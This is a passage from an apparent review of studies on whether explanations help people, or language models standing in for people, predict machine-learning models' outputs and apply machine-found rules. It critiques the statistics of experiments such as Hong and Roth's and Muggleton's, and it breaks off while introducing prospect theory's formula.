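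In January 2026, Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They selected 50 StrategyQA questions and prepared seven follow-ups to each. In the first phase, participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted whether it would answer yes or no to a follow-up. In the second phase, they predicted again after also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. GPT-4 was almost three years old by then, so we can infer little from the results about how well newer models explain themselves.

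The 28 participants were university students, and 22 of them used language models regularly. They had to predict yes or no even if they had no idea, and they wrote a sentence or two about how they had made each prediction.

Language models wrote three of the seven follow-ups. The other four changed the original question in a fixed way:

- A flipped premise removed something the question took for granted. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" became a question about a France with a president instead of a king.
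- Added context supplied a relevant fact, such as that the animal in a question about pets is a wild tiger.
- A word swap replaced a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- A quantifier change replaced a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one, such as "some".

The table shows how often participants correctly predicted GPT-4's answers, with 100 questions of each type in each phase.

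| Type of follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Flipped premise | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Word swap | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantifier change | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The overall gain is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, or 2 percentage points. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain. The differences between types of follow-up are even less certain. Everyone also did the two phases in the same order, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. The results are consistent with explanations helping modestly or not at all.

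The type of follow-up mattered much more than the explanation. Before seeing any explanation, people predicted correctly 82% of the time when the follow-up changed a quantifier but only 36% when it flipped a premise, which is worse than guessing. In the full set of questions, the models' answers changed after 53% of flipped premises, so always predicting the original answer would have scored about 47%.

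One item shows why an explanation may not help with a flipped premise. GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and it answered no. Its reasons included that the objects have different purposes, that their shapes and weights differ, and that the game would probably damage the Oscars. The follow-up supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the second reason but leaves the other two. To predict the new answer, a participant needs to know which reasons the original answer depended on, and a list of reasons doesn't show that.

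Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read that certain programs give free lunches to eligible students, and used this to infer how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether schools guarantee lunch. Other explanations distracted participants, some of whom abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer.

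Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised the weaker model's score by about 31 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. But the scoring was different, because the language models could decline to guess and this counted as a wrong answer.

Scoring declined questions as wrong accounts for much of the difference. When GPT-4 wrote both the chain-of-thought explanations and the follow-up questions, the weaker model's score rose from 48% without explanations to 81% with them, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, roughly half the reported gain.

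The language models' predictions also agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about half the time for coin flips. The models' gains from explanations are therefore poor estimates of how much the same explanations help people. Later tests with only language models as predictors have had mixed results. Chain of thought helped much more than post-hoc explanations in Hong and Roth's follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but ordinary models' explanations didn't help in *Would this change your answer?* (2026).

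### What the successful explanations had in common

People's predictions improved most clearly when an explanation told them something they would not have assumed and could easily apply to a new case. The two weights used to price an apartment met both conditions. The eight weights were just as informative but took too much work to use. GPT-4's reasons for rejecting the Oscars were easy to read but didn't determine an answer to the follow-up question.

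The comparison between kinds of model is rougher because the tasks differed. Slack and colleagues' participants could see the entire model while they answered, whereas Hong and Roth's had to generalize from an explanation of a single answer. The second task is harder even if the explanation is accurate. People can also rely more on what they already know, which raises the baseline. Prediction is harder still for open-ended writing. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader might infer that a news summary will mention the main event, but not how the summary will be worded.

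These results suggest stating a rule about gambles itself, rather than describing it, whenever it is short enough. The invented rule from earlier, with its cutoff at a third of the prize, gives a definite output for every problem it covers. "People consider the size of the prize but dislike risk" may be a fair description of the same rule, but a reader can't work out from it whether to answer 70% or 30% for a sure $6 against a 50% chance of $20. Most people also already believe it, so it would probably add little to their untaught predictions.

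### Predicting, trusting and correcting a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model rely on it more when it is right and catch its mistakes when it is wrong. Participants guessed the model's prediction for an apartment's price, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The model was generally more accurate than they were, so following it closely would have improved their estimates.

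People who saw the two weights did not follow the model more closely. Their estimates differed from its predictions by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, a gap that was not significant. In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave an estimate before they saw the model and then revised it. Again, people with the two visible weights moved no closer to the model's predictions.

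Reported confidence is not a reliable substitute for either measure. In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature model with its weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The difference disappeared in the second experiment.

To test whether people could catch an error, the researchers included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not, even though they had the best chance of working out what had gone wrong.

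Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the model's weights put people at a disadvantage. The weights may have overloaded people and distracted them from the odd layout. People who simulated the model well may also have anchored on its inflated price. Those who could not see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would account for the layout, so they guessed a lower price. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

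A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the simulation step. People who saw the weights still did worse, valuing the apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not see them. Warning people that the apartment was unusual brought both averages down to $1.27 million. People who saw the weights could therefore correct the model's error, but often didn't notice it.

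A researcher who wants people to find the flaws in a discovered choice rule should therefore test that ability separately from simulation. One way is to show participants a choice problem, ask what share of people would take each option, then reveal the rule's prediction and let them revise their answer. The researcher would score the revised answers against what people actually chose. Participants who give their own estimate first should be less likely to anchor on the rule's prediction. The test should include some problems where the rule is badly wrong.

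## Can people apply a machine-found rule they could not find themselves?

People can sometimes apply a machine-found rule that they could not find themselves, at least when the rule is short and uses ideas they already have. In the clearest experiment, only 1 of 22 students worked out a rule from examples, but the others applied it fairly well once they had read it. Later experiments, with harder tasks or longer explanations, mostly found no benefit, and one explanation made people perform worse.

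### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for a learning system, each stricter than the one before. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

- **Weak learning:** the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- **Strong learning:** it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as a set of logical rules.
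- **Ultra-strong learning:** it also teaches the rule to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

Most modern machine learning, such as a neural network that predicts choices between gambles, meets only the weak criterion. A formula found by automated search meets the strong criterion once it is written out. The ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people, and Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to run one in the three decades after Michie proposed the criterion.

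Because the comparison is with people who study the data alone, the criterion favors rules that are hard to find but easy to use.

### A rule that one student in 22 found

Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. The students knew some logic and Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of logical rules. They read that they worked in a chemistry laboratory and had observed 21 reactions between substances with names such as aa and ab. Each reaction was one of two kinds, q1 or q2. They also saw ten test results for pairs of substances, five "exothermic" and five not. The puzzle was to work out what made a pair exothermic.

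Metagol, a system that learns logic programs from examples, solved it with four rules. Each rule names one sequence of two reactions: q1 then q1, q1 then q2, q2 then q1, or q2 then q2. In plain words, they say:

*A pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from the first substance to the second.*

For example, a q2 reaction leads from ac to ag, and a q1 reaction leads from ag to an, so ac and an are an exothermic pair. The substances aj and ap are not an exothermic pair, because a single reaction links them, and neither are ab and aq, which are three reactions apart. The puzzle is a relabeled family tree, in which q1 means "is the father of", q2 means "is the mother of", and the four rules list the four ways to be someone's grandparent.

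Twenty-two students first tried to find the rule and then answered seven questions. Five questions asked whether a given pair was exothermic, and two asked which substances would complete a pair. These students then read Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then read the rules and answered the questions.

Of the 22 students who looked for the rule, 13 wrote down an attempt and one got it right. That student also answered every question correctly both times, so Muggleton and colleagues excluded them from the average scores, which are out of 7.

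| | Before seeing the rule | After seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rule at once (21 students) | – | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Practice could explain some of it, but the students who saw the rule from the start also scored much higher than those who had only the examples (4.33 against 1.76). The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant, so it's unclear whether searching for the rule first helped students use it.

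These gains look larger than they are, because students could answer "don't know", which scored nothing. Guessing every answer would average about 3 out of 7. The students who averaged 1.76 probably often chose "don't know", and part of the gain came from the rule giving them the confidence to try. Even so, both averages after students saw the rule are clearly above 3.

The questions covered the same 21 reactions and came directly after the rules. In a companion experiment, the program stayed on the page beside the questions. If this experiment used the same layout, it tested whether students could apply a rule they could see, without having to remember it or use it on new material.

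The claim that students "could not find" the rule also needs some qualification, because the whole session took about 20 minutes and every student already knew what a grandparent is. They failed to recognize a familiar idea in unfamiliar data. People may miss some rules about choice in the same way. The invented rule from earlier, with its cutoff at a third of the prize, would be hard to spot in a table of choice rates but takes one division to use. However, real choice rates are noisy, while the chemistry examples contained no errors.

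### Explanations that helped and one that did harm

In their 2020 study, Ai and colleagues taught people to win the game that disguised noughts and crosses as a contest over islands. A system called MIPlain had learned how the first player can force a win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain words, they are:

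- **Win in one move:** make the move that wins.
- **Win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **Win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can play the two-move win.

Everyone practiced on nine positions and learned which of two moves was right in each. One group also read why the right move worked and the wrong one failed, with the relevant parts of the board highlighted. The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group, who were recruited online and had middling scores before the training.

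The people who read explanations did better than the others on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and no better on one-move wins. On three-move wins, their scores fell after the training (p = 0.005). Only the drop on three-move wins would pass a strict correction for multiple tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.017 when comparing three kinds of position. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect in either direction.

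The test used rotated or flipped positions, and the explanations were no longer available, so people had to remember the strategy for part of an hour and recognize where it applied. The experiment did not test whether they could use it in another game.

Ai and colleagues also asked 30 people to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had read explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. The researchers deliberately asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures understate how well people could describe the strategies. Still, the results suggest that someone can read a rule in words, get better at using it, and still be unable to state it.

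### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and if using it is easier than solving the problem without it.

The limit on taking in a rule rests on the idea that learning is a search through possible rules. Ai and colleagues estimate how many possibilities people can search as

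B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of separate rules a person can take in, m is the number of templates that a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in one rule. For a group of university students they used n = 4, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which gives 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy needs seven rules when written out in full, and with n = 7 the formula gives about 34 billion. The researchers argue that an explanation past the limit does harm because people learn only part of the strategy and then act on the fragment.

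The limit on use compares two costs. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a computer would hold at each step as it applied the rule, and compare the total with the cost of a solution that uses as few concepts as possible. In their count, making one move costs 34:

- 12 for the request, which consists of the action, the board and a blank for the result
- 21 for the action with the boards before and after the move
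- 1 for confirming that the move is legal

The two-move rule reduces work on this measure because a player can count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies, whereas people using the one-move rule do what they would have done anyway, so it doesn't reduce their work.

The window fits the results, but this experiment is not an independent test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit, n, from how much of the three-move strategy people managed to describe. They got about two rules for the online participants and four for students, then took the harm on three-move wins as confirmation that seven rules were too many. A proper test would set the limit with one group of people and predict the results of another. The symbol counts also measure a computer's work, and nobody checked whether they match the effort people make.

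### Teaching a long rule in parts

If a long rule does harm because people learn only a fragment, teaching it in parts might help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging short ordered lists into longer ones. A version of Metagol learned rules for merging and sorting. It needed three rules for sorting if it had already learned to merge, and five if it had not.

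Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two at a time. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and the other half learned to sort first. Within each half, some people also read explanations of merging based on the machine's rules. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analyzed the 79 with middling scores on a short reasoning test. They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one.

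People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had predicted the lack of effect on merging from the cognitive window, because the machine's rule was no easier to carry out than the obvious method.

Learning merging first may have helped people sort as much by shortening the delay before the sorting test as by letting them build up from simpler ideas. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test. The others had lessons and a test on merging in between, which gave them time to forget. The researchers acknowledge that the position of a lesson can affect how well people recall it.

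They also argue that explanations led people to better strategies. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and read explanations, 13 used something like quick sort at least once in the test, compared with 7 during practice (p = 0.031). Quick sort is an efficient method that picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier, and sorts each group. But the test had eight problems and the practice only four, so people had twice as many chances to use it. As a share of attempts, quick sort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. This is weak evidence that the explanations changed how people sorted.

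### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these two studies came from templates written by hand, and a specialist has to write new ones for every subject. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this step in a 2025 trial. The task was to find the faulty part of an electrical circuit in as few tests as possible. A learning system called Hopper had found the strategy of choosing the test that divides the possible faults most evenly.

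Two language models trained on code described Hopper's programs in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three language models then scored the explanations. The researchers checked the top quarter for errors and picked one for each of three lessons.

The trial compared 40 people who had only examples with feedback, 62 who also read the language models' explanations, and 42 who read short explanations written by experts. After the lessons, each person chose which test to make first in each of 15 problems, five about circuits, five about a clog in a network of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

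Each choice's score was the uncertainty it would remove, as a share of the most any available test could remove. With eight possible faults, for example, a test that splits them four and four removes one bit of uncertainty, while a test that separates one from the other seven removes about 0.54 bits.

The table compares all three groups on each kind of problem. H is the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, which is larger when the groups' scores differ more.

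| Problems | H | p |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits (taught) | 2.28 | 0.32 |
| Water pipes (transfer) | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ordered lists (transfer) | 1.77 | 0.41 |

None of the differences is significant. The trial can't show whether the strategy would transfer, because people who read explanations did not clearly learn it better for circuits. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, since a comparison between groups of 40 and 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

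The language models used as judges rated the automated explanations above the handwritten templates, which isn't surprising, because they were instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail. Two of the three judges also gave scores of 8 and 9 to an explanation whose method was wrong for many circuits.

For the final lesson, the experts told people in 38 words to work out the two groups each test would create and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version contains the same rule, but readers have to pick it out of more than 300 words that introduce four imaginary tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder".

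Some evidence suggests that the shorter explanations worked better. Among the 56 people who started well, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either other group (p = 0.046 and 0.038). Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They also seem to have judged who started well by the first test problem, which came after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who was in the subgroup. The result is worth testing again with starting performance measured before any teaching.

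### Descriptions of strategies that people already use

The rules in these experiments tell people how to solve a problem, whereas a discovered rule about choice describes what people do, whether or not their behavior is sensible. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) worked on descriptive rules in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*.

The data came from a planning game in which players choose a path through a network of circles, each hiding a gain or a loss. Before choosing, they can click a circle and pay a small fee to see what it hides, so their clicks show what they looked up while planning. A program called Human-Interpret sorts similar sequences of clicks into groups and fits a statistical model to each group. It then looks for a logical formula that reproduces the model's clicks and uses a dictionary to translate the formula into English.

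The program found five strategies in the clicks of 180 people. Four matched strategies among the 79 that researchers had earlier found by hand, and those four covered about half of what people did. One was to look only at the final circles on each path until a 48, the best possible outcome, turned up. The automated analysis took about 20 days, including writing the dictionary, while the manual analysis took about 120.

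The program may also have shown that a version of this strategy, in which people check neighboring final circles together, is more common than the researchers had thought. It attributed 31% of behavior to this version, while the earlier analysis by hand attributed 0.36%. Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that the earlier analysis counted most of these cases under the more general strategy.

The program missed a strategy that appeared in about 6% of trials, in which people stop after finding the second-best outcome twice in a row. Its dictionary had no term for "second-best". The output is readable partly because researchers chose familiar terms in advance, but that choice also limits what the program can discover.

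Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the automated descriptions are about as understandable as those written by people, citing the descriptions themselves as evidence. Some are clearer than others. The one for the neighboring-circles strategy has three steps, several nested conditions and an instruction to "GOTO step 1". The researchers wrote the one-line summary beside it by hand, so people still helped put the strategy into words.

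A better check would be a simulation test, in which participants read a description, look at a partly revealed network and say which circle the strategy would click next. Skirzyński and colleagues report that in earlier work people easily understood flowcharts from a related program, and that the flowcharts could help them plan better. But that program explained strategies a machine had learned to earn high rewards, so following one could improve a person's results. Following a description of what people already do need not improve their results, so the natural measure of success is how well someone predicts the next click.

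Such a test would still have to distinguish between predicting the model and predicting the people. The program described one group with the rule "Do not click." This matched the statistical model of the group perfectly, but its fit to the group's actual clicks was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone followed the rule exactly. Anyone could easily learn this rule and use it to predict the model perfectly, yet often be wrong about the people in the group.

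## Can a language model stand in for the human participants?

A language model can help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on people, but its score is a poor estimate of how well people would do. The main reason to use one is cost. *Rules or Weights?* paid 340 people £7 each for about 27,600 answers in total, or roughly 9p per answer. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings on a language model for about $7. Each setting required 20 predictions, so paying people 9p per prediction would have cost more than £40,000.

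To stand in for human participants, researchers have trained a small algorithm on what a participant would see, prompted a large language model to make the predictions, or written a model of how a participant remembers and reasons.

### Training an algorithm on what participants would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses trained models, called SimEvals, as stand-ins for human participants. For each question, researchers record everything a participant would see, such as the features of a case and an explanation of a model's prediction, and pair it with the correct answer. They train an ordinary machine-learning model, the stand-in, on some of these pairs and test it on others. They repeat this for each kind of explanation, and once with no explanation. If the stand-in does well with only one kind of explanation, that kind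 contains information the others lack.

The question in one experiment was whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. Eighty people on Mechanical Turk answered the same kind of question, 20 in each of four conditions. Three of the groups saw a score for each feature, from LIME, SHAP or a GAM. LIME's score estimates how the output changes as the feature rises, which almost answers the question. SHAP's score is the part of the prediction attributed to the feature, which can be positive even if raising the feature would lower the output. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature.

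| Explanation | Algorithm, after 16 training examples | People, after 15 practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The algorithm correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that would help. But people who saw LIME's scores did 25 points worse than the algorithm, and their results varied widely. Chen and colleagues think many of them learned to use the scores and others never did.

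SimEvals also ranked explanations in the same order as the human averages in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, with LIME first, Anchor next and no explanation last. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm saw an explanation of every test item, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants never did. With LIME and 100 training examples, the algorithm scored 100%, perhaps because the explanation contained the answer.

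A high SimEval score therefore shows that the information is present and that some reader can use it. A low score is harder to interpret because a person may have background knowledge that a small algorithm lacks.

### Prompting a language model

An LLM simulator already has background knowledge and needs no special training. Poché and colleagues gave theirs a prompt that follows the stages of a human test. They wanted to explain text classifiers, including one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography.

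The prompt first describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most for each class. A concept is a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, which the researchers describe using the words that trigger it most strongly. The prompt then shows 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. The language model then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new biographies, which come without explanations.

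Poché and colleagues wanted to rank methods of extracting concepts. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, with the same method in first place. That doesn't tell us whether rankings from human participants would be similar, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of it.

When the prompt used the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's score, since the model could read a biography and name the occupation itself. The researchers therefore added versions that replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in these versions.

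### How simulators bypass the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), by Poché and mostly new coauthors, repeated and extended the experiment. It found that simulators can score well without learning about the classifier, whether or not the prompt hides the class names. The study used six datasets, four language models and three kinds of explanation: concepts, attributions that mark influential words, and written rationales. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

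Some simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets after seeing only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's predictions. Matching every correct prediction would contribute only 0.5, so these simulators must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts were probably hard for both to classify. For example, both might label a surgeon's biography "physician" if it mostly describes seeing patients. A person who predicts a choice rule's outputs from their own preferences has the same advantage.

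Adding explanations changed little. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points. Rationales made no reliable difference, and attributions significantly helped only one simulator. Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four, mostly did worse with explanations.

Even the quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. In a test with three classes (dentist, physician and surgeon), one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against that class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

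On a set of movie reviews, the simulators nearly always gave the true sentiment, so they matched the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered scores.

The explanations may have had little to add, so these results do not prove that the simulators ignored them. The clearest gains came on texts that express similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without explanations and so had more room to improve.

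Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut but creates another, called label leakage. Suppose the prompt calls surgeons Class_0, and a new biography describes someone who performs heart operations. The simulator can identify this person as a surgeon but can't determine which label to give. If an explanation associates Class_0 with the concept "surgeon", the simulator can answer Class_0. The explanation has revealed what the label means, but not how the classifier distinguishes surgeons from physicians.

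One baseline used explanations like this, in which every concept is just the name of a class. It raised the average score over no explanation by only 0.002 when the class names were visible, but by 0.138 when they were hidden, more than any real method did. Deleting the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well. Some of the real methods' gains may therefore come from leakage too.

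*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends several controls:

- Include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, to separate simulating it from solving the task.
- Include a baseline that leaks the labels. If it ranks first, the test is rewarding leakage.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples to get stable scores, and report the size of each effect along with its significance.
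- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

All four simulators were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they could also solve more of the tasks without them.

### Attributions compared with rationales

An explanation can also improve predictions by giving the simulator information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this with three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions,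 with the range across the three models.

| Explanation of the original answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

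A fixed template that quoted one sentence helped much more than fluent rewording. Single words were nearly useless, probably because they gave too little context.

Much of the benefit from chain of thought had little to do with the particular model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's score by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. In one example, the new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help predict any careful reader's answer. This led GPT-5-mini to correctly change its prediction from a date to "no answer".

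The researchers also tried a different stand-in, a small model trained on the explanations. The two methods agreed fairly well about chain of thought, but gains from attributions under one method did not reliably appear under the other. The study had no human participants, so we can't tell which method is closer to how people would use the explanations.

### Where people and language models agree

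Researchers can check whether language models can stand in for people by rerunning a human experiment with the models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reran a 2023 experiment by the psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne. The human participants learned to predict an app's judgments about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. The explanations they saw stated either what caused each judgment or what would have changed it.

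The two best of seven language models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched every conclusion about how accurately people predicted what the app would do, but did poorly on those about how confident they felt. Its accuracy also differed from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that the original study may have been in the models' training data, which would make this partial agreement less impressive.

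*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models. The study closest to a simulation test taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Participants scored 63.6% with explanations of what would change a prediction, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Language models probably know the equation behind these predictions, so the researchers gave the models an invented dataset with features called x1, x2 and so on.

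Eight of the 14 models put the three conditions in the same order as people did. Random ordering would match one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models. Across all five studies, the average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model can rank two explanations correctly even when its scores are far from people's, as long as its error is about the same for both. For example, if a model scores 20 points above people with the better explanation and 21 points above them with the causal one, its scores are 83.6% and 82.4%, which is the right order. If the second difference were 23 points, the model would score 84.4% with the causal explanation, and the order would reverse.

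Language models are therefore most reliable as stand-ins when explanations differ a lot in how much they help people, but the differences in human experiments are often only a few points. Testing with language models can also give a badly wrong estimate of the size of a benefit. In Hong and Roth's study, self-explanations raised language models' scores far more than people's. Asking language models to rate explanations is no safer, since their ratings were misleading in the 2025 trial in which people learned to find faults in circuits.

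### Building in human limits

*Rules or Weights?* uses CoXAM, a model with limited memory and a penalty for taking time, as its stand-in. CoXAM represents someone who has studied either a linear model's weights or a decision tree and must predict an AI system's output. The researchers first had 24 students think aloud, and identified seven strategies for using these explanations. Some students multiplied each feature's weight by its value and roughly added up the results. Others noticed only which features had high values and whether those features raised or lowered the prediction.

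CoXAM treats each weight or part of the tree as an item in memory with an activation of

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + ε

where tⱼ is the time since the person's j-th use of the item, m counts the ways in which it differs from what they are trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The person remembers the item only if A is above their personal threshold.

For example, suppose someone read a weight once, 100 seconds ago. Ignoring noise and mismatches, its activation is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If they also used it 25 seconds ago, the activation rises to ln(0.1 + 0.2), or about −1.2. A person with a threshold of −2 would forget the weight after the single reading but remember it after the extra use.

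CoXAM also accounts for time, allowing one second to read a number, two for each mental calculation, and some more to decide. A controller learns to choose strategies that are likely to be right, with a penalty for each second they take. When the penalty is larger, CoXAM checks fewer features and makes more mistakes.

The 340 participants predicted an AI system's judgments about wines or mushrooms, sometimes while looking at the explanation and sometimes from memory. People who had studied a decision tree for mushrooms scored 78.7% when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't, whereas a language model with the tree in its prompt always has access to it.

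CoXAM's accuracy matched people's closely on forward simulation. Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and test condition, the correlation was 0.91 and the typical error was 1.8 points. The match was weaker on counterfactual simulation, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had fitted three parameters to each person's answers on the same trials. The comparison doesn't show that CoXAM can predict how new people will do with a new explanation. It also left out 300 people who failed a comprehension check. And CoXAM can use only the strategies its designers gave it, so a new kind of rule might require another round of interviews.

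### What a language model already knows about choice

Rules about human choice are especially hard to test with an LLM simulator. Its training text very likely includes accounts of prospect theory and typical human choices, and perhaps the choices13k data itself. Without reading the rule, the simulator could give a good estimate of how many people would take a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20. Renaming the features, as Kenny and colleagues did, would remove this advantage, but it would also turn the test into arithmetic, as it would for people.

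An explanation can also help a language model by naming a theory. "People choose as prospect theory predicts" might be enough for the model to recall the formula and the published parameter values, but someone who has never heard of the theory would learn nothing from it. As with the word "surgeon", the explanation relies on knowledge the simulator already has.

One check is to change the rule and see whether the simulator's predictions change with it. For example, if the researcher raises the invented rule's cutoff from a third of the prize to two-thirds, a sure $9 falls below the cutoff for a $20 prize, and the rule's output drops from 70% to 30%. A simulator that still predicts 70% is not using the rule it was given.

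If a simulator passes this check, the rule is stated clearly enough for some reader to apply it, but a person with limited memory and time may still be unable to. For instance, seeing all eight weights of the apartment-price model did not help people predict its output. A language model could probably have done the multiplication easily, so testing one would not have revealed that people would struggle.

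## Why can a short formula be hard for a person to use?

A rule's formal complexity is its written size, such as its number of symbols. Its usability is how accurately and quickly a person can apply it with a given set of aids. A short rule can be hard to use because a few symbols can stand for arithmetic that most people cannot do in their heads. The formula for prospect theory fits on a line or two, but most people could not use it without a calculator.

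### One rule as a formula and as a table

Suppose a gamble pays a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Prospect theory gives it the value

V = w(p) × x^0.88

where w(p) is the decision weight that replaces the stated probability:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponents 0.88 and 0.61 are Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains. A sure amount has a weight of 1, so its value is the amount raised to the power 0.88.

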